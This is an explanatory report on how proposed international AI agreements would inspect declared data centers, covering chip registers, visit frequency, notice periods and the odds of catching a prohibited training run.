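# Routine visits and permanent inspectors at AI data centers in proposed international agreements

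## What inspectors would check at a declared data center

Companies train large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the power, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have been working out how countries could agree to limit that training and check each other's compliance. In most of their proposals, countries report where their AI chips are and then let inspectors in. A site reported this way is a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven include on-site inspectors.

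No agreement of this kind is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". What exists is draft treaty language and a body of studies, of which these are the main ones:

- March 2023, study. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designs a system in which chips keep records for inspectors to examine later.
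- 2023, study. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looks at what nuclear agreements can teach about checking rules on large-scale training.
- November 2023, treaty text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would create a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.
- August 2024, study. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, survey ten ways to detect forbidden training or forbidden data centers, and how a cheat might get round each.
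- November 2024, study. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate which methods are ready and which need years of research.
- July 2025, study. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper of the research organization RAND, set out six largely independent layers of checking.
- September 2025, treaty text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book treaty for short, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.
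- November 2025, treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rework that draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hence "the MIRI agreement". They write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Why the agreements rely on chips

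Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, or weights, through an enormous number of small calculations. At the largest scale, according to Shavit, this takes hundreds or thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results very quickly, which requires faster connections than the graphics cards in gaming computers have. A training run of this size therefore needs a big, expensive installation that uses a lot of power, and the organizations that own one are usually large enough to regulate.

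Code and data are hard to track because anyone can copy them onto a drive. Computing hardware is an easier target, according to Ansari, for three reasons: large training runs draw enough power to notice, governments can withhold advanced chips, and people can measure how much computing a run uses. Governments can withhold chips because the supply chain is unusually narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

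The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, equal to that of one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that performs 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement puts the H100's capacity at three to ten times that of most home computers. A room with three servers of eight H100s each holds 24 H100-equivalents.

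A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a training run needs approval or is illegal. The book treaty and the MIRI agreement would both ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have states supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴, so training another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal. Other proposals are far more permissive. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and half the proposals give no figure.

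Both drafts exempt clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from declaration, partly because training in the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, is close to impractical on so few chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that they train in an 8-bit format, which doubles their speed, and reach half their theoretical maximum, so together they deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but take two years to reach 10²⁴.

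The number of FLOP used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that pace, 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve after four years what 10²⁴ achieves at the start, so they want to restrict research on algorithms as well.

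### What a state would declare

Both drafts give a state 120 days from entry into force to gather every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared sites and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the AI chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.

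The connections between machines help to decide what counts as one cluster. Chips in separate buildings count together if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, so an owner could turn two exempt rooms into one declarable cluster by rewiring them. Recording chip identifiers only "where available" looks like a weakness, because inspectors can count a chip that has no identifier but cannot tell whether it is the same chip they counted last time.

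*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) draws a longer list from nuclear practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and has them list the material at each facility by type, quantity, location and form. Krawec's equivalent for data centers, a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", would cover chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body exists to demand it.

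In addition to these hardware inventories, the MIRI agreement would have a state report how it plans to use the hardware, by submitting all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting any training run above 10²² FLOP.

A register also doesn't help with undeclared sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break down first. Satellites can reliably identify a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary-looking cooling. Inspectors at a declared site could help with this problem mainly by noticing that registered chips are missing.

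### Counting the chips and finding out what they did

Inspectors need to confirm that the declared chips are all present and that nobody has tampered with them. They also need to establish what the chips have been computing.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. They are much less confident about establishing what the chips are used for. Inspectors could re-run part of the declared work and compare the results, but that requires a computing facility that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Ansari likewise rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but says cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained still needs research and development.

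An inspector walking the aisles can read serial numbers, compare them with the register, follow the cables and look for broken seals. But the racks look the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions with an old model or training a banned new one. Even among training runs, Shavit writes, there is "no easily-observable difference" between a model for social benefit and one for criminal misuse, because the hardware is the same and only the code and data differ. Uranium enrichment raised a similar problem, since the same types of centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured.

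Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Inspectors on a walk-through also see the building only on that day. If a forbidden run ended the week before, the chips may be back at ordinary work when they arrive.

Inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off and check the cabling between chips. Cabling matters because, with 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues note that slow cables would in effect limit chips to running existing models.

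In most other cases, someone has to read records or code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 study, proposes that inspectors review submitted training code for new AI methods, and perhaps run AI-text detectors over the training data if the rules limit machine-written text. Unlike counting servers, this is desk work for AI specialists.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking declared uses of chips and searching for undeclared ones. Inspectors might confirm that a permitted training run took place exactly as the operator described it and still not know what the same chips did for the rest of the month. They would therefore need to account for all of the chips' working time.

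### The inspection checklist

Wasil and colleagues list seven things for inspectors to examine at a data center, without claiming that the list is complete. Much of the list concerns hardware. Inspectors would catalog chip identifiers and match them against the declared inventory, confirm that only approved chip models are in use, and look for signs of tampering. The tampering check has a precedent in nuclear inspections, where IAEA inspectors examine numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened or moved the sealed items.

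Inspectors would also check that the site's total computing speed stays below any agreed limit. Once they have a chip count they trust, this is mostly a matter of multiplying it by the chips' rated speed. A 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre, one of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, sets a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which a site would reach with about 101,000 H100 chips at their rated speed.

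Two items on the list concern what the chips have computed. Activity logs would let inspectors see whether the chips were used only for declared purposes and within declared limits, and whether they ran only licensed code. Records and transcripts of large training runs would let inspectors reconstruct how a developer produced a model. The remaining item, security measures, is the vaguest. Inspectors would verify that the site follows "required security protocols", but Wasil and colleagues do not say what those protocols are.

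Inspectors would rely heavily on activity logs, but suitable ones do not exist yet. In a note to one of their diagrams, Wasil and colleagues concede that inspections will probably not detect unauthorized training unless states require chips that keep such logs. The H100 chip has built-in counters for operations, memory access and power use, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Shavit instead proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory.

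Wasil and colleagues list "doctoring logs" and hiding unauthorized hardware as ways to defeat a data center inspection. An operator with something to hide would have good reason to falsify the logs first. The checklist also doesn't specify how many chips to examine or when a discrepancy becomes a violation.

### Three forms of access

How much inspectors can learn from these checks depends on when they are present. Wasil and colleagues describe three arrangements. Periodic inspections are routine visits that need no suspicion of wrongdoing. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors are on site at all times to catch violations, such as tampering with hardware, as they happen. The book treaty and the MIRI agreement also call for continuous checking, though cameras and other equipment could do part of it. Challenge inspections are short-notice visits prompted by a suspected violation, on the model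 of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The proposals set no interval for periodic visits, so inspectors could come every month or every two years. If the logs are trustworthy, the difference might be tolerable, because inspectors could review the time since their last visit. Without trustworthy logs, a training run that starts and finishes between two visits could leave nothing for inspectors to find except the records the operator chooses to show them.

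## How often inspectors would visit

In both the book treaty and the MIRI agreement, the articles on declaring data centers and checking chip use give no interval for routine visits. The drafts do set other numbers, including deadlines for registering and moving chips. Inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within, for example, 12 hours. The book treaty also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country.

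States would instead accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage". Under the drafts, this "may include" inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, operators' declarations of what the chips are doing, and re-running some of that work as a check. A site could meet this standard with inspectors in the building every day, or perhaps with cameras and sensors running all the time and a technician coming twice a year to service them.

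A technical body would decide how often inspectors visit. Under the book treaty, this is the secretariat of a new International Superintelligence Agency, whose proposals need a majority on a 15-member council. Under the MIRI agreement, it is a Coalition Technical Body. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so either could block more frequent visits, including visits to its own sites. A reluctant host would still face some pressure to accept them, because the drafts require owners to switch off any chips that the technical body judges it cannot adequately verify.

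Events would trigger some visits. In both drafts, inspectors may watch when a state moves chips and must oversee their destruction. The MIRI agreement also requires American and Chinese inspectors, "physically present at the training facility", to approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. At a large site, this could come close to a permanent posting. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about 17 minutes, so a developer running many experiments of that size would need inspectors on hand most days. Under the book treaty's looser rule, a reported run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

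### What the 90-day register gives inspectors to check

However often inspectors visit, they need a record to check the racks against, and the register gives them a recent list of the chips that should be in the building.

Inspectors can also use the transfer notices and destruction certificates to calculate what should have changed since the last update. Suppose a site's last register lists 20,000 chips, and the state has since given notice of 500 leaving and 200 arriving. Inspectors who visit on any day after those transfers should find 19,700. The operator cannot explain a shortfall by saying that some chips broke and were thrown away, because broken chips still count. A surplus matters just as much, because it means the site has acquired chips that nobody reported.

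Inspectors need to know about past deliveries and repairs to tell whether a gap in a rack matters. Regular updates mean they have to reconstruct at most about three months of that history.

The 90-day deadline applies to the state's written updates, however, and does not require inspectors to visit. If inspectors came once a year, they would check about one update in four against the actual racks. If someone removed chips after one visit and returned them before the next, inspectors would count them both times and would need cameras, seals or records from other sites to discover that the chips had left.

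### Baker's inspections by random sample

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) works out how inspectors could use a register of this kind. Baker uses the scheme to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mostly with methods that already have a track record in nuclear arms control, but does not recommend it as policy.

The appendix assumes an agreement with three obligations. States must report the location and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. They must keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites, facilities that destroy old chips, and vehicles moving between these sites for a limited time. The chips must also keep certain design features, which could include devices that record how the chips are used.

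To detect diverted chips, inspectors would pick a random sample of identifiers from a site's list and require the operator to produce those chips. An operator who had sold some of them could claim that the missing ones had been shipped the day before. To counter this, Baker would require sites to hold every chip for a minimum period between receiving it and shipping it on. The 14-day notice rule in the two draft treaties would have much the same effect, since a chip could not legitimately be in transit without a notice on file.

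Inspectors would need a different search to find unregistered chips, because a sample drawn from the register cannot include them. They would count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers on some of them. They would also search areas that supposedly hold no chips, compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could move a rack out of one room while they were inspecting another.

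Inspections for tampering also start from a random sample of identifiers. The operator gives inspectors access to the sampled chips, and they look for signs that someone has altered the required features. Baker also proposes inspecting chips soon after production, and suggests combining the different checks in one visit, as inspections under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did.

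The last opportunity for diversion comes at the end of a chip's life, when an operator could falsely report melting down a batch of chips and then sell them. Inspectors could attend the destruction, with cameras as a supplement. Alternatively, the agreement could require owners to store old chips for a set period before destroying them, so that by then the chips are obsolete or unusable and hardly worth stealing. This would spare inspectors some trips, but someone would have to guard a growing stock of chips.

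Baker does not say how long the holding and storage periods would last or how often inspectors would visit. Baker does say that inspections should often be "short-notice, randomly timed" and rely heavily on sampling.

A second appendix does contain numbers. To compare the burden with that of nuclear inspections, Baker estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. The formula is:

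n = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of chips inspectors examine in a year, F is the number of rounds of examination that year, and p is the desired chance of detection. M is the number of chips a serious violation would need, and N is the number of chips in the pool that inspectors sample from. Baker assumes that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that the pool holds 2.5 billion chips, which is deliberately far more than production at the time would suggest. Under these assumptions, inspectors would examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

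Baker does not state the value of F behind these figures, but they follow only if F is 1, meaning one round of examinations a year. That fits the assumption that the violation lasts a year, because a yearly round would then fall within it. Monthly rounds with the same sample size would raise the number of chips examined each year twelvefold, to between about 690,000 and 6.9 million.

Shorter violations would require more frequent inspections, but not necessarily many more chip checks per year. Suppose a cheat used 60,000 chips for two months instead of 10,000 for a year, then put everything back as it was. Inspectors would need six rounds a year to be sure of overlapping with the violation, but they could examine a sixth as many chips each time, because six times as many would be in violation. In this simple model, the yearly total would stay at roughly 580,000 checks. Each extra round would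 still add travel and disruption, which the model doesn't include.

Baker also compares the number of inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and estimates of the number of large data centers in the world ran from 100 to 1,000. Spreading the same number evenly over those sites would give each one 3 to 29 visits a year. Baker does not do this division or recommend such a rate, and calls the calculations extremely rough. Still, the result suggests that visits every few weeks or months would be within the range that states already accept for nuclear plants.

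### Trial audits at the largest clusters

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing inspectors much more slowly, in the last of an International AI Agency's five phases of growth. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then share their methods, and then use international summits to agree on common standards. In the fourth phase, the agency would monitor compliance remotely, at first by checking that companies had published what they promised and later through cryptographic checks on the chips. The fifth phase would add trial audits inside data centers.

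Belfield would confine these audits to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring features. They would not need to read training code or learn what the site was working on.

The time between audits would matter less under this plan, since the remote system would monitor the chips between visits. But inspectors would depend on tampering leaving traces that lasted until they arrived. If an operator could disable a monitoring feature for six weeks and restore it without leaving evidence, a yearly audit would probably miss it. The plan also depends on chips having monitoring features worth inspecting, and smaller sites would not be audited during the trial.

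Belfield also proposes random audits as part of a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would track advanced chips from factory to data center. Auditors would not have to examine every chip or visit every seller, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that random checks would "probably be enough" to find evidence of diversion. As with the trial audits, Belfield gives no interval or sample size.

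On-site inspection is a long-term goal in this plan, and Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. Belfield also thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is the more likely outcome. Audits frequent enough to satisfy allies might be far too infrequent for the United States and China, the two rivals at the center of the MIRI agreement.

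### Ways of setting the frequency

The simplest rule is to visit every site on the same regular schedule. Nuclear inspection works partly this way. At most of the roughly 700 facilities under safeguards, inspectors take a full physical inventory once a year, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. Anyone can tell whether inspectors have kept to such a schedule, and no country can complain that its sites are visited more often than another country's. But if the dates are predictable, an operator who is cheating can plan around them. The rule also wastes effort, since a room with 24 H100s would get as many visits as a campus with 100,000.

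Inspectors could instead visit larger or riskier sites more often. Similarly, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sorts chemicals into three schedules by threat and varies the intensity and length of its inspections with the risk, as Wasil and colleagues describe. For data centers, size would be the easiest measure because the register already records it. Scher and colleagues consider phasing in declarations by size, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declaring in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but they do not attach visit intervals to these size bands. An owner might try to move into a lower band by splitting one site into two, though the rule that counts well-connected buildings as a single cluster would make this harder.

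Risk is harder to measure. The MIRI agreement would vary verification according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Scher and colleagues expect that data centers with a history of frontier training might need closer monitoring, while sensitive facilities might allow "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". A military AI data center could fit both descriptions, and the draft does not specify which should take priority. Scher and colleagues also concede that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if states see them as unfair.

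Setting a yearly total of inspections for each country avoids having to rank the sites. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and the book treaty's cap of 20 challenge inspections has the same form. If the inspecting side chooses where to go, every operator has to be ready for a visit, even one that was inspected last month. But the total has to grow with the number of sites. With 18 visits a year and 200 data centers, inspectors would reach each one about once every 11 years on average. Such a total is also usually a maximum, so it protects the host from too many visits but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

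Letting inspectors decide how often to visit allows them to respond to what they find, such as a register filed late or an unusual power reading. It also makes visits hard to predict, which is why Baker favors random timing. But this discretion makes inspectors harder to hold accountable. A country that receives many visits can accuse them of bias, and an inspectorate that lacks the money or courage to keep visiting could make fewer and fewer visits without breaking any rule.

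An agreement could combine these methods. It could guarantee each site a minimum number of visits, with more for the largest sites, and let inspectors choose the dates and add visits when something looks wrong. None of the drafts and studies discussed here includes this full combination.

### Whether the number belongs in the treaty

Both texts leave out details of this kind because their drafters expect a real AI treaty to leave many of its numbers to other documents, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its inspection rules. That 1970 agreement, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, does not specify how inspections work, and each country settled those details separately with the IAEA. The drafters describe the numbers they did provide as guesses, included to make the text more concrete.

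A fixed inspection rate could also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually allow more use of AI "with fewer inspections", so a rate that was right in the first year might be excessive in the fifth, or too low if someone found a faster way to train AI. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors and later spread to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker draws on this history to recommend starting with a limited system that has flexible powers and can expand when the political will exists.

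Disagreement over the number of inspections can also prevent an agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed on a single number, how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

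There is also a good case for specifying the number of visits in the treaty. Scher and colleagues make part of it when they defend their FLOP thresholds, arguing that numerical limits prevent disputes about what vaguer wording means. "Continuous" verification seems likely to cause such a dispute, since one government could read it as inspectors on site and another as a working camera. A specified number would also give inspectors a right to enter that they would not have to renegotiate with each host.

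Timing is another reason to agree on at least a starting figure in advance. The IAEA could go thirteen years without a model agreement, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only near the end of that period. The AI drafts require states to declare their sites within 120 days, and inspectors would presumably want to see those sites soon after. If the frequency were still under negotiation, a reluctant state could admit almost nobody for years without technically violating the agreement.

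Setting a number of inspections in a ratified treaty does not guarantee that they will take place. The United States and Russia suspended their New START inspections when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA, whose inspection arrangements lie outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, continued its work through the pandemic. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that having a standing agency with its own inspectors may matter more than which document sets the number of visits. The MIRI agreement is closer to New START in this respect than the book treaty is, because the United States and China would each pursue their own verification.

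One compromise would be to write a number of routine visits into the treaty and let a majority of the executive council change it. The book treaty does this for challenge inspections, which it limits to 20 a year, whereas a formal amendment needs the consent of every party. It would also be useful to let the agency raise the number of routine visits at short notice. Both drafts allow the agency's head to change the training thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous, but they do not extend that emergency power to the methods for checking chip use.

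## Visit dates, notice and the length of a training run

Inspectors can catch a prohibited training run in progress only if they arrive before it ends. The run might last weeks or only a few hours, depending on the FLOP limit and how many chips the operator uses.

### How quickly a site could reach the limit

In an appendix to the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would take about 2.8 hours with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1.2 days with 10,000, and 11.7 days with 1,000. The table also scales their figures to two other limits.

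| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 11.7 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |

Like the earlier figures for 16 chips, these times assume an 8-bit format and half the theoretical maximum speed, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". A developer who used a 16-bit format at the same efficiency would need twice as long, or 5.6 hours on the largest cluster. The calculation also assumes that ten times as many chips finish ten times as fast, but larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication and breakdowns.

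The operator can also use only some of the site's chips. A site with 100,000 chips could put 10,000 on a prohibited run and leave the rest serving customers. The run would then take 28 hours instead of three, but the site would look much more normal from outside.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can take only a few hours because it is far smaller than the largest runs, which last weeks or months. Training gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 14 hours.

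Training time is proportional to the number of FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁶ would multiply every figure by 100. Inspectors would then have 11.7 days to catch a run on the largest cluster, but only because the agreement would allow much larger models. If states cut the limit to a third each year to offset better algorithms, the 11.7 days would shrink to 3.9 after one year and 1.3 after two.

The 10²³ column applies to further training of existing models, for which both drafts set a lower limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them openly, so an agreement cannot stop people from using them, but it could stop people from modifying them heavily. An operator with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10²³ FLOP limit in 17 minutes.

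Scher and colleagues want to secure the largest clusters first because those clusters can reach the limits soonest. Officials would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline roughly matches the time the smallest cluster in the group would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The appendix does not apply this reasoning to later visits. If it did, inspectors would return to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents about once a day and to one with 1,000 about every ten days.

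### Fixed and random dates

If inspectors come on the first of every month, an operator who knows this could start an 11.7-day run on the second and finish more than two weeks before the next visit. Any run longer than a month would overlap with a visit, although the operator could pause it for the day.

If visits come at random, no start date is safe. Let λ be the average number of visits per day and T the length of the run in days. Divide the run into n short intervals. The chance that a visit begins in any one of them is λT/n, so the chance that none begins during the whole run is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The chance that at least one visit begins during the run is therefore:

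P = 1 − e^(−λT)

The next table applies this formula to the run lengths above, counting a month as 30 days. None of the proposals includes this calculation, so the figures are only an illustration.

| Length of run | One visit a month on average | One a week | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 0.4% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 1.2 days | 4% | 15% | 69% |
| 11.7 days | 32% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 117 days | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

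Monthly visits would almost never coincide with a 2.8-hour training run, and even daily visits would miss it about nine times in ten. To have a 90% chance of arriving during such a run, inspectors would have to visit every 1.2 hours on average, which in practice means a permanent presence. The same chance would require a visit every 12 hours for a run of 1.2 days, every five days for a run of 11.7 days, and about every seven weeks for a run of 117 days.

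With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, random visits work best at small sites. A monthly visit would very probably coincide with a prohibited run on 100 chips. Occasional visits are least likely to coincide with a prohibited run at the largest sites, where an agency might want to send most of its inspectors. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, visits every five days would have a 90% chance of coinciding with a prohibited run even at a site with 100,000 chips.

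An operator who cheats repeatedly faces a higher risk, because the formula depends on the total time spent cheating. A hundred separate runs of 2.8 hours add up to 11.7 days, so monthly visits would have the same 32% chance of coinciding with at least one of them.

Random dates have a drawback too, because they can leave long gaps between visits. With an average of one visit a month, there is a 5% chance that nobody comes in a given three-month period. A 30-day run would have a 37% chance of passing without a visit, whereas fixed monthly visits would be certain to overlap with it. Inspectors could instead come once in each calendar month, on a random day. But if they came on the third, the operator would know that there would be no more visits that month. A yearly cap creates a similar problem once inspectors have used up their visits. One solution would be to schedule some visits and add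 others at random, with no fixed total.

All these percentages are upper limits on the chance of catching a run in progress. Inspectors who arrive during a run still have to recognize it, which is hard to do by looking at racks. The percentages also assume that the operator has no warning.

### How much warning operators would get

Neither the book treaty nor the MIRI agreement sets a notice period for routine visits. The technical body would presumably decide it along with the other verification methods. The drafts contain several deadlines that a reader could mistake for a notice period.

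The 24-hour deadline applies only to challenge inspections. Under *Article X* of the book treaty, a majority of the Executive Council must approve the inspection, and the host must then grant access within 24 hours of the agency's request. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The MIRI agreement has the same deadline, but the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

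An operator could get even more warning through the dispute procedure in both drafts, which gives a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to explain itself. If the other state asks for an inspection only after that, the operator has had most of a week to prepare.

In 24 hours, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete eight runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Searching vehicles would make it harder to remove chips, but a trained model is a file that someone can send over a network. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides might also monitor network traffic entering and leaving data centers to reduce the risk of anyone moving models improperly.

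For chip transfers, the state instead gives the agency 14 days' notice and chooses the date, so inspectors who come to watch the transfer surprise nobody. In an emergency, a state may move chips first for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. If inspectors arrived unannounced and found chips missing, an operator could try to cite this exception, and the inspectors would then have to find the chips at their supposed destination.

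The 12-hour rule applies to every declared data center, so it would help with routine visits. But it covers only the journey from an international airport and does not oblige anyone to let inspectors in when they arrive. The operator might also have up to 12 hours to prepare if border officials recognized the inspectors at the airport and called the site.

The drafts' closest provision to a general access rule covers the period when states gather their chips into declared sites. States must then give inspectors "timely access" to facilities, transport hubs and records, but the drafts do not define "timely" in hours.

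The idea of surprise visits comes from the studies. Ansari includes "periodic or surprise inspections" in a survey of verification methods, and Baker favors short notice to prevent cover-ups. Neither says how short the notice should be.

According to Baker, states under the IAEA's standard agreements on nuclear inspections had to admit inspectors within 24 hours. States that accept an Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement developed in the 1990s, must admit them within two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The shorter notice took decades to achieve. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would once have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". Each state also had to ratify its own Additional Protocol, so the protocols spread slowly.

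In return for accepting shorter notice, countries with an Additional Protocol get fewer inspections of their declared nuclear facilities once the IAEA concludes that they have no undeclared ones. Negotiators of an AI agreement could offer a similar trade, but it would be riskier because inspectors would find it much harder to rule out hidden clusters of a few hundred chips.

### What an operator could hide in time

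Even two hours' notice gives an operator more than enough time to stop a prohibited training run, which takes a single command. Training software normally saves its progress at intervals, so the operator could resume the run after the inspectors left and lose very little work. Inspectors who give notice therefore have almost no chance of seeing a prohibited run in progress, even if they choose their visit dates at random.

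The same problem could arise after inspectors arrive. In one arms control precedent Wasil and colleagues describe, inspectors begin with a tour and then draw up a detailed inspection plan. At a data center, that would give staff plenty of time to stop a program. Inspectors would need to see a list of running jobs within minutes of arriving, preferably from equipment the operator does not control.

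Installed chips are much harder to hide. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Workers would have to disconnect and carry out 52 servers an hour to remove them all within 24 hours, past anyone watching the exits. At a site with only 24 chips, they could load all three servers into a van in a morning. Advance notice therefore makes little difference to a chip count at a large site, but could make the count at a small site badly wrong.

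Cabling also takes time to change. If an agreement used slow cables to limit chips to running existing models, an operator would have to install fast ones before a prohibited run and remove them afterwards. For 10,000 chips with one cable each, that means handling 10,000 cables twice. Inspectors could give a day's notice and still have a good chance of finding some of the fast cables. If the limit were only a software setting, the operator could restore it in seconds.

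Inspectors who give short notice should also still be able to find any broken seals, altered chips or hidden rooms. Employees will remember what they worked on, although notice gives managers time to coach them or send them home.

Stopping a program in a hurry could leave evidence. If thousands of chips went idle two minutes after the inspectors called, the site's electricity meter would show a sudden drop. The drop would not prove that the work was illegal, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask what had been running. A careful operator would switch the chips to a harmless task instead of leaving them idle.

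Inspectors could learn more from a surprise visit if the operator had already declared what the chips were doing. Baker mentions a similar nuclear practice, the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which operators file information about their material before they know whether inspectors will come to check it. A data center operator could likewise declare each day's work in advance, and inspectors could compare the declaration with what they found running. An operator who was cheating would have to file a false declaration without knowing whether anyone would check it. Advance notice of a visit would still weaken this method, because the operator could change the work to match the declaration before the inspectors arrived.

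### Unannounced inspections in the strictest audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent audits for AI companies that includes unannounced inspections. It defines four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they must trust the company. Audits at the lowest level last a few weeks and rely largely on what the company tells the auditors. At the second level, auditors spend months examining documents, interviewing staff and testing systems, but they still cannot detect undisclosed training runs.

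At the third level, auditors stay for several years and can examine any part of the company. With adequate records of computing use, they could detect large undisclosed training runs. But Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party would not rely on this level when the stakes were very high, because a company might have compromised the monitoring equipment or the chips.

The fourth and highest level is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary for verifying cooperation between the United States and China. Auditors could inspect facilities and interview staff at short notice, and would also make "regular unannounced inspections". Brundage and colleagues do not say how many hours count as short notice or how often the unannounced inspections would happen.

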